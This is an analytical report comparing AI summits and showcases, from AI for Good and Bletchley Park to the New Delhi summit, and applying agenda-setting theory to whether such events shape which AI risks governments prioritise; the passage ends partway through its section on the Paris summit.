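# How AI summits and industry showcases shape which AI risks governments attend to

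## The events compared: AI for Good, the summit series and similar forums

AI summits are public meetings where ministers, technology companies, researchers and campaigners discuss artificial intelligence, usually with journalists present. One of the two best-known series is AI for Good, a yearly summit and exhibition in Geneva that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has run since 2017. The other is a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

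Hosts and critics often speak as if these meetings set the agenda on AI. Agenda-setting means influencing which issues get attention, not what people conclude about them. A summit might influence which AI risks governments attend to, or it might only reflect a change of mood that an election, a new product or a rival power had already caused. The answer may differ between events because they vary so much in size and purpose.

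### AI for Good

The first AI for Good Global Summit ran from 7 to 9 June 2017. ITU organised it with the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs technology prizes, and 20 other UN agencies. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017), the aim was to find uses for AI against poverty, hunger and disease, and also ways to keep its development safe and ethical.

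The first summit, in 2017, drew 499 participants from 93 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good Summit 2018 Overview*, a slide deck for the following year's meeting. Industry was the largest group, with 43% of participants, followed by UN bodies and non-governmental organisations with 29% and universities with 13%. Only 9% came from governments. The exhibition was still modest. For 2018, ITU planned an exhibit area outside one of the meeting rooms, open to sponsors, universities and start-ups, with the humanoid robot Sophia among the demonstrations.

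By 2019, attendance at the AI for Good summit had passed 2,000, with participants from over 120 countries, according to ITU's *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019). ITU (2025) reported more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries at the 2025 summit, held at Palexpo, Geneva's convention centre. That year's exhibition had 150 companies, 100 of them robotics firms, according to China Daily's *Force for Progress* (2025).

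ITU's figure of 11,000 covers both AI for Good and a second UN meeting, on digital development, held in the same building that week, though people often repeat the number without saying so. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives the next year's total as more than 12,000 people from 177 countries, again for the whole of what ITU called Geneva Digital Week, but the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) reported it as the attendance of AI for Good alone. In *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, Richardson, who attended, estimated that AI for Good itself drew about 4,000 people. ITU has better records than an attendee, but the estimate suggests that the combined totals could overstate the summit's own size by a wide margin. The summit has grown since 2017, but it is harder to tell how steeply.

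Members of the public can register. In 2026 ITU introduced a participation fee but exempted its member states, UN agencies, civil society organisations (groups that are neither state nor business, such as charities and unions) and anyone under 18 (ITU, *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July*, 2026).

### The summit series

The government summits have no permanent organiser. Each host country chooses the title, guests and format, and the four so far have little in common beyond belonging to the same series.

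The UK held its invitation-only AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government planned to limit it to around 100 participants to keep the discussion small, according to its public introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit as the prime minister's representative, wrote that company places would go only to firms "building the most powerful models". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he said this was to put those firms under scrutiny and denied wanting to shut the others out. The government's final list of organisations, published the day before the summit, did not follow that rule strictly. It included Sony, Salesforce and the security firm Trail of Bits alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also named 27 foreign governments, including China's.

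South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Heads of government met only by video, for 90 minutes according to Asia Business Daily, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. The Philippine News Agency counted 19 countries, plus the UN and the European Commission, in *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024) describes the guests from outside government as "select" leaders from industry, universities and civil society, so this summit was also by invitation. South Korea's foreign ministry ran a separate all-day AI Global Forum alongside it, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

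France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at over 1,000, while an Indian politician who compared the summits a year later said a few thousand. By either figure, the Paris summit was at least ten times the size of the one at Bletchley Park, though attendance was still limited to a guest list.

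The India AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first in the series that was not invitation-only and the first in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Entry was free to anyone who registered, until the organisers paused registration because the site was full (Outlook Business, *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21*). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 22 heads of state or government, delegations from more than 100 countries and over 300 exhibitors. The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

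### How many people came to New Delhi

At least three totals are in print, and they differ by a factor of two.

The figure of 300,000 comes from Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a former Indian IT minister, who cited a reported attendance of "over 300,000 already" on 18 February, halfway through the event, while defending the organisers against complaints of chaos, according to Lokmat Times' *Unlike thousands elsewhere, lakhs turned up for India AI Summit* (2026). At the closing press conference, the serving IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a figure of more than 500,000 visitors to the exhibition, according to the state broadcaster Akashvani News' *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). The highest number, approximately 600,000 in person plus 900,000 online views, comes from Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a page on a website of Vaishnaw's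 ministry.

The dates can explain part of the conflict, since a running total of 300,000 in midweek could well have reached 500,000 or more by Saturday. But in March, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, still gave 300,000 for the whole event. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, also by people who attended, gives more than 250,000 registrations. Reports of the minister's remarks about the opening day differ too. Voice&Data's *Vaishnaw apologises for Day 1 chaos at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives more than 70,000 people, while Mukesh's *Over 2.5 Lakh At AI Summit In Delhi On Day 2* (2026) gives over 250,000, which may be a confusion with the registrations.

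It is also unclear what the officials were counting. A few days after the close, Akashvani News' *India AI Impact Summit & Expo provides common platform* (2026) called the half million a "footfall", which usually means entries through a door, so a student who came on four days would count four times. None of the officials explained the method, and each had a reason to prefer a large number. Several hundred thousand entries seems a fair reading, but the number of different people is unknown.

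### Shanghai and the UN Global Dialogue

China's own event, the World AI Conference, has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018. The city government and national ministries organise it, and it combines a large trade fair with speeches and meetings on how to govern AI. At the opening session in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Other governments treat attendance as a form of diplomacy. Richardson noted that at AI for Good in 2026, a representative of Kazakhstan mentioned the Shanghai conference and coordination with China as part of his country's regional cooperation.

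The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the newest of these forums. The UN General Assembly convened it, and it first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. All UN member states could take part, along with experts and civil society groups. Its second meeting will be in New York in May 2027. The similarly named "AI Governance Dialogue", which ITU held inside AI for Good in 2025, was a separate event with no mandate from the General Assembly.

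The Global Dialogue and AI for Good were closely connected in practice. Both met at Palexpo, and ITU helped run the Dialogue's secretariat. The programmes overlapped on 7 July, when AI for Good opened with live demonstrations and start-up competitions while governments were still debating at the Dialogue.

| Event | Date and place | Host | Admission | Size | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good Global Summit | Yearly since 2017, Geneva | ITU, with UN partners and Switzerland | Open registration; a fee since 2026, with exemptions | 499 in 2017; over 11,000 in 2025 and over 12,000 in 2026, both counted with other UN events | Talks, exhibition, competitions |
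| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park | UK | Invitation | About 100 | Small-group discussions, then a smaller leaders' meeting |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024, Seoul and online | South Korea and UK | Invitation | 19 countries, plus the UN and the European Commission | Video conference of leaders, ministers in person |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Invitation | Over 1,000 | Leaders' summit and conference |
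| India AI Impact Summit | 16–21 February 2026, New Delhi | India | Open and free on registration, until full | 300,000, over 500,000 or about 600,000 | Leaders' summit, hundreds of sessions, trade exhibition |
| World AI Conference | Yearly since 2018, Shanghai | Shanghai city government and Chinese ministries | Tickets and invitations | Hundreds of exhibitors | Trade fair, speeches, governance meetings |
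| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 6–7 July 2026, Geneva | UN General Assembly | All UN member states, with experts and civil society | Part of the 12,000 for the whole week | Debate among governments and others |

### Negotiating, exhibiting and speaking

An event of this kind can serve three different purposes. Governments can negotiate a text, which officials mostly draft in advance and ministers then endorse. Exhibitors can show products to buyers, investors and the press. Leaders, such as presidents and chief executives, can speak to an audience much larger than the one attending.

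The Bletchley Park summit produced a declaration and gave the British prime minister a stage, but it had no trade fair. AI for Good has an exhibition and speeches, but its 2025 governance dialogue ended with a summary report by the two co-chairs, which does not require governments to agree on the wording. The New Delhi summit combined a declaration, a stage for leaders and a trade fair. Ninety-two countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, more than 20 leaders came, and the sale of exhibition space brought in about 670 million rupees, according to Business Today's *RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026* (2026). That is slightly more than the 650 million rupees the government told parliament it had spent on the summit by 9 March, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

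The Brookings participants called the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". By floor space and crowds they were surely right, but diplomacy also took place in other rooms, where a visitor to the trade fair would see little of it.

The most common comparison in the literature, between 100 people at Bletchley Park and 600,000 in New Delhi, is misleading because the first figure counts participants in a discussion and the second counts visits to a fair. The number of countries whose governments took part grew from 28 (the UK and its 27 guests) to a little over 100, which is roughly a fourfold increase rather than the 6,000-fold one the headline figures suggest.

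### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Much of the argument over these events is about which AI risks governments should attend to first. Some people would start with catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large-scale harm from AI, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Others would start with present harms, which AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, job loss and environmental damage.

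People who put catastrophic risk first argue that a disaster of that size might leave no chance to learn from the mistake, so governments would have to act before there were any victims. Others put present harms first because, they argue, AI already has victims, many of them with little political voice, and a state that cannot deal with a biased hiring system is unlikely to manage something far more powerful. Some also suspect the companies' motives. When the UK chose to concentrate on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, critics saw a way for companies to keep products already on sale from being regulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calling the phrase an "undefinable moving-target term".

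Disagreement over which AI risks to address became public at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating many types of harm from AI, including physical, psychological and economic harm. It then chose two risks for the summit: misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and to international bodies already working on them. Trade unions and civil society organisations called the result a "missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*.

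This division of labour was sensible if summits are valuable for the work done there, because repeating what other bodies were doing would have wasted two days. But if they are valuable because they get the attention of prime ministers, which is scarce, sending an issue to another forum was a demotion, since fewer prime ministers would be listening there.

The two sides of this disagreement overlap. The guests at Bletchley Park included the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign on catastrophic risk, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for work on discrimination and corporate power. In the chair's statement, the UK government recorded that participants found misuse and loss of control particularly pressing, and that they also had a substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society. Many people hold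 both concerns. Someone can fear an engineered pandemic and object to a faulty welfare algorithm, and may want the same remedy for both, such as independent testing before deployment. Some harms also fit both categories: an AI-assisted cyberattack can empty a pensioner's bank account or shut down a power grid.

By the New Delhi summit, being left out had become a prominent worry for many governments. They feared that they could not afford the technology or that the systems on offer might, as the Brookings participants put it, "not fit their needs". This worry fits neither side of the dispute well.

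## What agenda-setting theory says a summit can do

The governments that worried in New Delhi about being left out of AI may have developed that worry at summits or already had it when they arrived. Researchers studying newspapers, small-town politics and UN conferences have struggled with the same problem since the 1950s. Their theories describe several ways a meeting can change what governments attend to, each of which would leave different evidence in the record.

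### News coverage and voters' priorities

The modern study of agenda-setting began in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential election. Journalism researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters, whom they expected to be the most open to the news. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the election coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that served the town. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reported a correlation of 0.967 between the emphasis that major stories gave to the main issues and the importance that voters gave them, and 0.979 for minor stories. A correlation of 1 would mean that emphasis and importance rose and fell in exact proportion.

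Figures that high are rare in social science, but these cover only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, welfare and civil rights) and describe the voters as a group. They do not show whether any one voter's concerns matched the newspaper she read.

McCombs and Shaw also could not show who influenced whom. Editors may have shaped what voters cared about, or they may have printed what they knew readers already cared about, or the Vietnam War and unrest in the cities may have worried both groups. The interviews and the coverage came from the same few weeks, so the researchers could not tell whether the coverage or voters' concerns changed first. They conceded that the correlations were not proof, but they thought a common cause unlikely because hardly any voter could follow a presidential campaign except through the news.

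Unlike the voters in Chapel Hill, ministers have civil servants, intelligence reports and lobbyists as well as newspapers, so a government's priorities can come to resemble a summit's programme even if the summit has no influence on them. A match between the two is therefore weaker evidence of influence than the match found in Chapel Hill. The evidence would be stronger if the government's ranking of risks changed only after the programme came out, and moved towards it.

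*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field first studied the prominence of issues and later expanded to the prominence of their attributes. The distinction is useful here because all AI summits make AI more prominent, but they differ in which aspect they highlight, such as its dangers or its price.

### Issues that nobody raises

A list of the topics discussed at a summit leaves out those that never came up, and the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought much of politics took place in such omissions. His *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) starts from the observation that a society has far more potential conflicts than it can fight out, so its institutions inevitably favour some over others. "Organization is the mobilization of bias," he wrote. One of the surest ways to stop a conflict from growing is to provide no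 arena for it. He called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", because choosing what a dispute is about does much to determine who wins it.

He also argued that big conflicts displace small ones, so the main danger to any cause is a larger and perhaps irrelevant quarrel that takes the public's attention away, rather than a direct attack by opponents. In his view, the people involved matter as much as the subject. If Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the quarrel changes no matter what Harry does, so letting people in or keeping them out is itself a strategy.

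If Schattschneider is right that one conflict can displace another, a summit can draw attention away from the victims of a faulty welfare algorithm by spending the afternoon on loss of control, without anyone arguing against them. But displacement assumes a more or less fixed supply of attention, and Schattschneider called his scheme a point of view that could not be proved. Alarm about catastrophic risk might just as well bring new reporters and officials to the subject of AI, some of whom would then notice present harms. News studies and survey experiments can help settle which happens.

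Bachrach and Baratz (1963) took up Schattschneider's phrase in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. By "nondecision-making" they meant the practice of using the prevailing values, procedures and institutions to limit decisions to "safe" issues. In one example, from a study of a small American town, school administrators had real grievances. They knew that the town's leaders held rural values, that few of those leaders were professionals, and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. The administrators therefore kept their grievances to themselves, and the town never had to make a decision about them.

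In reply to the objection that no one can observe something that did not happen, Bachrach and Baratz argued that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the bias that suppresses it. At an AI summit, the researcher would need to find a proposal in a written submission or an early draft, establish that it disappeared, and find a delegate who can explain why nobody pressed it. A subject's absence from the programme is not enough evidence, since most subjects are missing because no one wanted to discuss them.

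By this definition, a host that announces an exclusion has made an ordinary decision. The UK government announced which risks its summit would leave out, so critics knew what to attack. A non-decision would be harder to spot. For instance, a delegation might want to discuss military uses of AI but never propose the topic because it expects the large powers to refuse.

Bachrach and Baratz warn that agreement does not prove power, citing the political theorist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only bills it will like can see them all pass without having any power over it. A summit host can likewise cut from the draft declaration whatever Washington or Beijing would reject, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence of the host's influence.

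### Policy windows

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, wanted to know why officials take up a subject when they do, often years after specialists first described it. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport. He defined the agenda as the subjects that officials and the people closely associated with them are paying "some serious attention" to. This definition suits AI summits better than one based on public opinion, because it concerns governments' own attention.

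In Kingdon's model, three "streams" run largely independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as problems, the policy stream of proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics stream of elections, changes of office and the national mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a model for ambiguous situations, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way, as they certainly can with AI.

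Change becomes possible when the streams meet in a "policy window". According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), this requires high attention to a problem, a workable solution, and policymakers with the motive and opportunity to choose it. Most windows close without a change in policy. Attention often shifts before anyone can think through the options from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand.

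A summit looks like a policy window whose date is known in advance. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners that summarises Kingdon, notes that some windows do open predictably. A host can use the date to bring a minister and a ready proposal together, but can hardly supply a change of government or of national mood, two of the events that the guide lists as opening a window. The guide also says that a window can close when people get the impression that someone has fixed the problem. A confident declaration might therefore reduce the attention that governments pay to a risk, and people who count declarations as successes would miss this effect.

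Kingdon's model calls for checking how old a proposal is and who promoted it. If a summit served as a policy window, the archives should show that a plan someone had earlier proposed without success was adopted around the time of the summit. A summit could still have influenced what governments paid attention to even if they adopted no plan. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats reaching the agenda and being adopted as separate steps, since governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas.

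### Framing

Two governments can give AI equal attention but worry about different things. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, traced such differences to "selection and salience". Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American news during the Cold War, which presented a foreign civil war as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, condemned their atheistic aggression, and offered US support for the other side as the remedy.

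The same four parts help in reading summit texts, which can define different problems and recommend different remedies without contradicting each other. If the problem is loss of control over powerful models and the cause is a race among companies, the natural remedy is testing, perhaps by an AI safety institute, a government body that also studies the risks of advanced models. If the problem is that poor countries cannot get the technology and the cause is the concentration of chips in a few hands, the remedy is cheaper computing.

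Entman's best-known evidence came from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they instead said that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it, although only the emphasis had changed.

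That was a hypothetical choice between two options, which is very different from a negotiation between governments with lawyers. Entman cautioned that a frame in a text is not guaranteed to influence its audience, whose existing beliefs may make them overlook it. He also criticised researchers who count positive and negative terms as if all were equally prominent. By that reasoning, ten mentions of "safety" in the preamble of a summit declaration could matter less than one in the title.

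Omissions can be as important as what a text includes. Entman noted that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. Negotiation between the two countries fell outside this frame, so it got little publicity and few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A widely accepted term can have a similar effect, because people who use another risk losing credibility or confusing their audience. If "frontier AI" became such a term, a ministry worried about an ordinary hiring tool would first have to explain why its subject belonged in the meeting.

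### Theories of events

Unlike these writers, management researchers were theorising about conferences when they coined the term "field-configuring event" for a temporary gathering that shapes the membership, vocabulary and priorities of a whole field. *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (Lampel and Meyer, 2008) gives six characteristics. The event brings people of different backgrounds to one place, lasts hours or days, and includes both ceremony and unstructured time to talk. Participants exchange information and work out together what it means, and they leave with contacts and reputations they can use elsewhere. Most AI summits clearly qualify. The leaders' video call at the Seoul summit is a doubtful case because it left little room for unplanned conversation.

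Lampel and Meyer distinguish events by their "field mandate". An event has a strong mandate when the field's main players grant it formal authority, or when it has a near-monopoly on legitimacy. An event with a weak mandate serves mainly as a place to meet, and influences the field through the cliques and projects that form there. The summit series has no permanent organiser and has competitors in Shanghai and at the UN, so its mandate is probably weak. If so, its main effects may lie in who hired whom, who later worked together and which terms they shared, rather than in its declarations.

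Organisers often fail to get what they wanted. Lampel and Meyer summarise a study of a three-day conference at Kykuit, New York, where the activist Rob Stuart meant to launch a national technology strategy for American non-profits. The foundation officers he had assembled backed another organisation, Npower, instead. The conference did reshape the field, but in a way Stuart did not want.

This literature may overrepresent events that mattered. Lampel and Meyer were introducing a collection of studies about consequential gatherings, and scholars have less reason to write up a conference that changed nothing. *On Melting Summits*, a long-run study of UN climate conferences, is a useful exception. It concludes that these conferences have not led to meaningful solutions, and looks for the reasons in differences in their structure and process. Lampel and Meyer also call consequential gatherings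 both "products and drivers" of a field. This is surely true, but it makes cause and effect harder to separate, because a growing AI industry produces more AI summits, which may in turn help it grow.

The political scientist Carl Death analysed summits as theatre, mainly through the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. *Summit theatre* (2011), which also covers the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, argues that the staging is "not a distraction" from government but one of its main techniques, although people commonly call a summit a failure if it produces no new treaty and see the spectacle as expensive cover for inaction. Leaders and companies act out responsible behaviour before a worldwide audience, which shows other governments and firms what is expected of them. This is government at a distance, or influencing conduct by example rather than command. The performers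 do not fully control it, since protesters can use the same stage. The Johannesburg summit drew some of South Africa's largest protests since the end of apartheid.

Death claims that the Johannesburg summit firmly established partnerships between governments and other groups, carbon trading, and communication strategies as main techniques for handling environmental crises. But governments had already written emissions trading into the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, so the summit can at most have strengthened it. His account is a persuasive reply to the view that spectacle is empty, but it cannot be tested if every well-attended summit counts as successful theatre. The test has to be whether a summit changes the conduct of anyone besides those who made the announcements, and if it doesn't, it probably did not work. It may have worked if, for example, a company that was never invited publishes the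 kind of safety policy its rivals promised there, or a ministry copies an institute that another country unveiled there.

### Four routes from a summit to a government's agenda

These theories suggest four ways a summit could affect which AI risks governments attend to. All four could operate at the same event.

A host sets a summit's scope by naming it, listing the sessions and circulating the first draft, which gives the host some of the power that Schattschneider described. If this has an effect, guest governments should later take up the listed risks and neglect the unlisted ones. The evidence would be strongest if the line between the two were so specific that the guests would be unlikely to have drawn it themselves. The main rival explanation is a change of government. A new administration may change its own priorities and choose a summit theme to match, while voters in other countries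 elect governments with similar views. The theme and the guests' priorities would then agree because of the elections rather than the summit.

Speakers can act like Schattschneider's Harry, the newcomer who changes what a dispute is about. A union leader on a panel brings up jobs, and a laboratory head brings up what the next model will do. Lampel and Meyer recommend programmes, attendance lists and sponsor lists as data. These show who had the chance to influence whom, but not whether anyone listened. Hosts also tend to invite people who are already influential, such as chief executives who can reach the prime minister without a panel. Better evidence of a summit's influence comes from speakers who had little access beforehand and whose arguments later appear in official papers.

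Demonstrations can influence officials by making what they show more salient. An official who has watched a model find a security flaw may remember it better than any report, but a dancing robot would make robots memorable without drawing much attention to any risk. If demonstrations have this effect, officials who saw one should cite it and act on it sooner than colleagues who stayed at home. The most obvious alternative explanation is a new model release, because a product that millions of people already use is vivid without a summit. On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, Donald Trump returned to office and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the summit was only one of at least three possible reasons for a government to change its mind that winter.

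Finally, a summit sets a deadline. Ministers dislike arriving with nothing to announce, so officials who have argued over a draft for a year may settle it within two weeks. Records of the drafting would show whether the deadline forced a decision that was still open. If the government had already made up its mind, the summit may have changed only the date of the announcement.

### A worked test of cause and reflection

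Suppose a host announces in January that its September summit will cover fraud that uses cloned voices, and leaves AI in hiring off the programme. A researcher counts the questions that members of parliament ask each month about both subjects, before the announcement and after the summit. The first count ends at the announcement because civil servants start to prepare as soon as they know the theme. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns give alternative results.

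| Questions per month | Before the announcement | After, if the summit moved the issue | After, if it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice fraud, countries that attended | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Voice fraud, countries that did not | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| AI in hiring, countries that attended | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Questions about voice fraud rise by 6 in the countries that attended, whether the summit moved the issue or followed a rise already under way. Comparing them with the countries that stayed away helps distinguish the two cases. If the summit moved the issue, questions in those countries rose by only 1, so its estimated effect is 6 − 1 = 5. If it followed, they rose by 5, and the estimate is 6 − 5 = 1. The hiring row gives a second check because it covers a subject the summit did not list. If questions about hiring rise just as fast, interest in AI as a whole has probably grown, perhaps because of a new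 product.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the summit both groups of countries would have changed by the same amount, which is a strong assumption when hosts invite governments that are already interested. The monthly figures for the previous year provide a partial check. If attention was already climbing faster in the guest countries than elsewhere, the estimate is too high. The method could also understate the summit's effect, because governments that watched from home may have responded too, as Death's account of summits as theatre suggests.

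Announcements need to be counted separately, over the whole year. If a government that normally makes one AI announcement a month makes none in July or August and three at a September summit, the summit only changed the timing. Three in September and the usual one in every other month would be a real increase, provided the September announcements contain something new.

The researcher could find evidence in the texts that the counts don't provide, by looking for an unusual phrase, definition or threshold and dating its appearances. A phrase that first occurs in the host's draft, then in the declaration and then in the laws of several guests suggests influence, especially if minutes or emails show officials discussing the summit text as they wrote. If the phrase was already in a national bill before the host announced the theme, the summit's drafters borrowed it from governments. Even when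 the phrase began in the host's draft, a ministry that had long planned a law might take its wording from the declaration because other countries would recognise it. The summit would then have influenced how the law was phrased, but not the decision to write it.

A summit's effect can also differ between host and guests. If an election changes the host's priorities in March, the host announces its theme in May, and guest governments with no such election follow in the autumn, the summit reflected the host's new priorities but may have changed those of its guests. The election is then only partly a rival explanation, since the summit could be how its effects reached other countries. Evidence for this would be a guest government whose own papers contain no sign of interest in the risk until the invitation arrived.

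## How each host chose the agenda

A summit theme that is new to the guests can already be familiar to the host. Planning papers, speeches and official introductions help show when the theme originated. In Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the hosts took much of the agenda from policies or opinions they already held at home. Even the British government at Bletchley Park was repeating warnings that scientists and companies had made earlier in the year.

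### Bletchley Park

The UK government published five objectives on 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit. The first four were a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, and topics for joint research, such as how to test what models can do. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people everywhere benefit from AI, so the agenda included benefits as a result of safety.

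A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) explained this emphasis in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He described loss of control as an unlikely risk that nobody needed to lose sleep over, but argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act, especially when many of the biggest developers were giving the same warning. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They had published it in May 2023, before the UK announced the summit, so the concern did not originate with the summit. Sunak also refused to "rush to regulate", asking how governments could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. An agenda of shared understanding and testing suited that position much better than binding rules would have.

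The summit's background paper covered more risks than the summit was meant to. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that officials were careful not to call policy, has sections on misinformation, job losses and bias as well as on misuse. It also raises the possibility that a few companies will dominate the market, and that competition will lead them to neglect safety. According to the paper, experts disagreed about the size of the risk from biological weapons, and studies had not established whether the models gave an attacker more help than a web search. The government knew about risks such as discrimination and market power, and could have used the same paper to plan a summit on them, but chose not to make them the focus.

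Officials also heard about them in person. The UK government counted 24 events before the summit. At these events, participants broadly accepted the chosen risks but also raised deepfakes, financial crime, job losses, discrimination and autonomous weapons. The government said these discussions helped shape the summit, but the wording of the summit's five objectives was the same on 31 October as on 4 September. Some consultation took place earlier, including a meeting with civil society groups in the week before the announcement, but most of the events came too late to change the scope.

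In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan, the UK technology secretary, listed four themes for the morning sessions: global safety and security, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. She acknowledged that some of these risks were already harming people. The fourth theme covered bias, jobs and misinformation together. The government's published introduction does not mention autonomous weapons, so their omission may be a non-decision, in which an issue is kept off the agenda.

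UK officials justified a separate summit on frontier AI by pointing out that several existing AI forums consisted mainly of rich countries. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists nine guests that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The summit gave these countries a say on frontier AI that the older forums had not offered. However, the UK had referred bias, misinformation and mass automation largely to those same forums, so Nigeria could discuss loss of control at Bletchley Park but could not attend the meetings meant to deal with discrimination that its citizens might already face.

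The invitation to China was the most disputed part of the guest list. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), the former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider and work with allies instead. Sunak replied in his speech that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

China's presence may have narrowed the agenda further. CSIS noted that the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to cover only criminals and other non-state actors, although China itself, including its industrial espionage, was a major worry in Washington. The UK had invited China in order to set aside the US-China rivalry, so it could hardly put that rivalry on the programme. This is an inference from what was missing, and the hosts may have had other reasons to leave out attacks by states, but it is plausible that China affected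 the agenda without having to object to anything.

The UK government wanted a small group of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". That is a reasonable rule for a two-day discussion, but it means that a guest government's later interest in frontier AI is weak evidence that the summit influenced it.

### Seoul

In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) announced that South Korea would expand the discussion beyond safety to include innovation and inclusivity. He used "innovation" to mean free and open research that would bring economic growth and help with problems such as climate change, and "inclusivity" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, wherever they lived and whatever they earned.

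Yoon connected these aims to South Korea's "Digital Bill of Rights", which his government had announced in September 2023. Its five principles were freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. South Korean policy therefore included "innovation", and something close to "inclusivity", before the Bletchley Park summit. The new themes did not originate as a reply to that summit, though they may have pleased governments that found it too gloomy.

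Safety remained the most developed of the three priorities. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists the goal of developing a roadmap for safety, but for the other two the goals are only to "emphasise" the importance of innovation and "champion" a fair sharing of benefits. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also puts safety first in the ministers' programme, which would start with the work of AI safety institutes and an interim scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. A second session would cover energy use, labour markets, misinformation and bias. Only six months earlier, Britain had sent labour markets, misinformation and bias to other bodies, and now its technology secretary was co-chairing a session on them. The division of labour at Bletchley Park was evidently one host's choice for one event, and a co-host with different interests could undo it.

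### Paris

France divided its summit into five workstreams. The record of a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, lists them as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance. Safety had been the main subject at Bletchley Park, but *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco's article for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes it as a subset of the French summit's workstream on trust.

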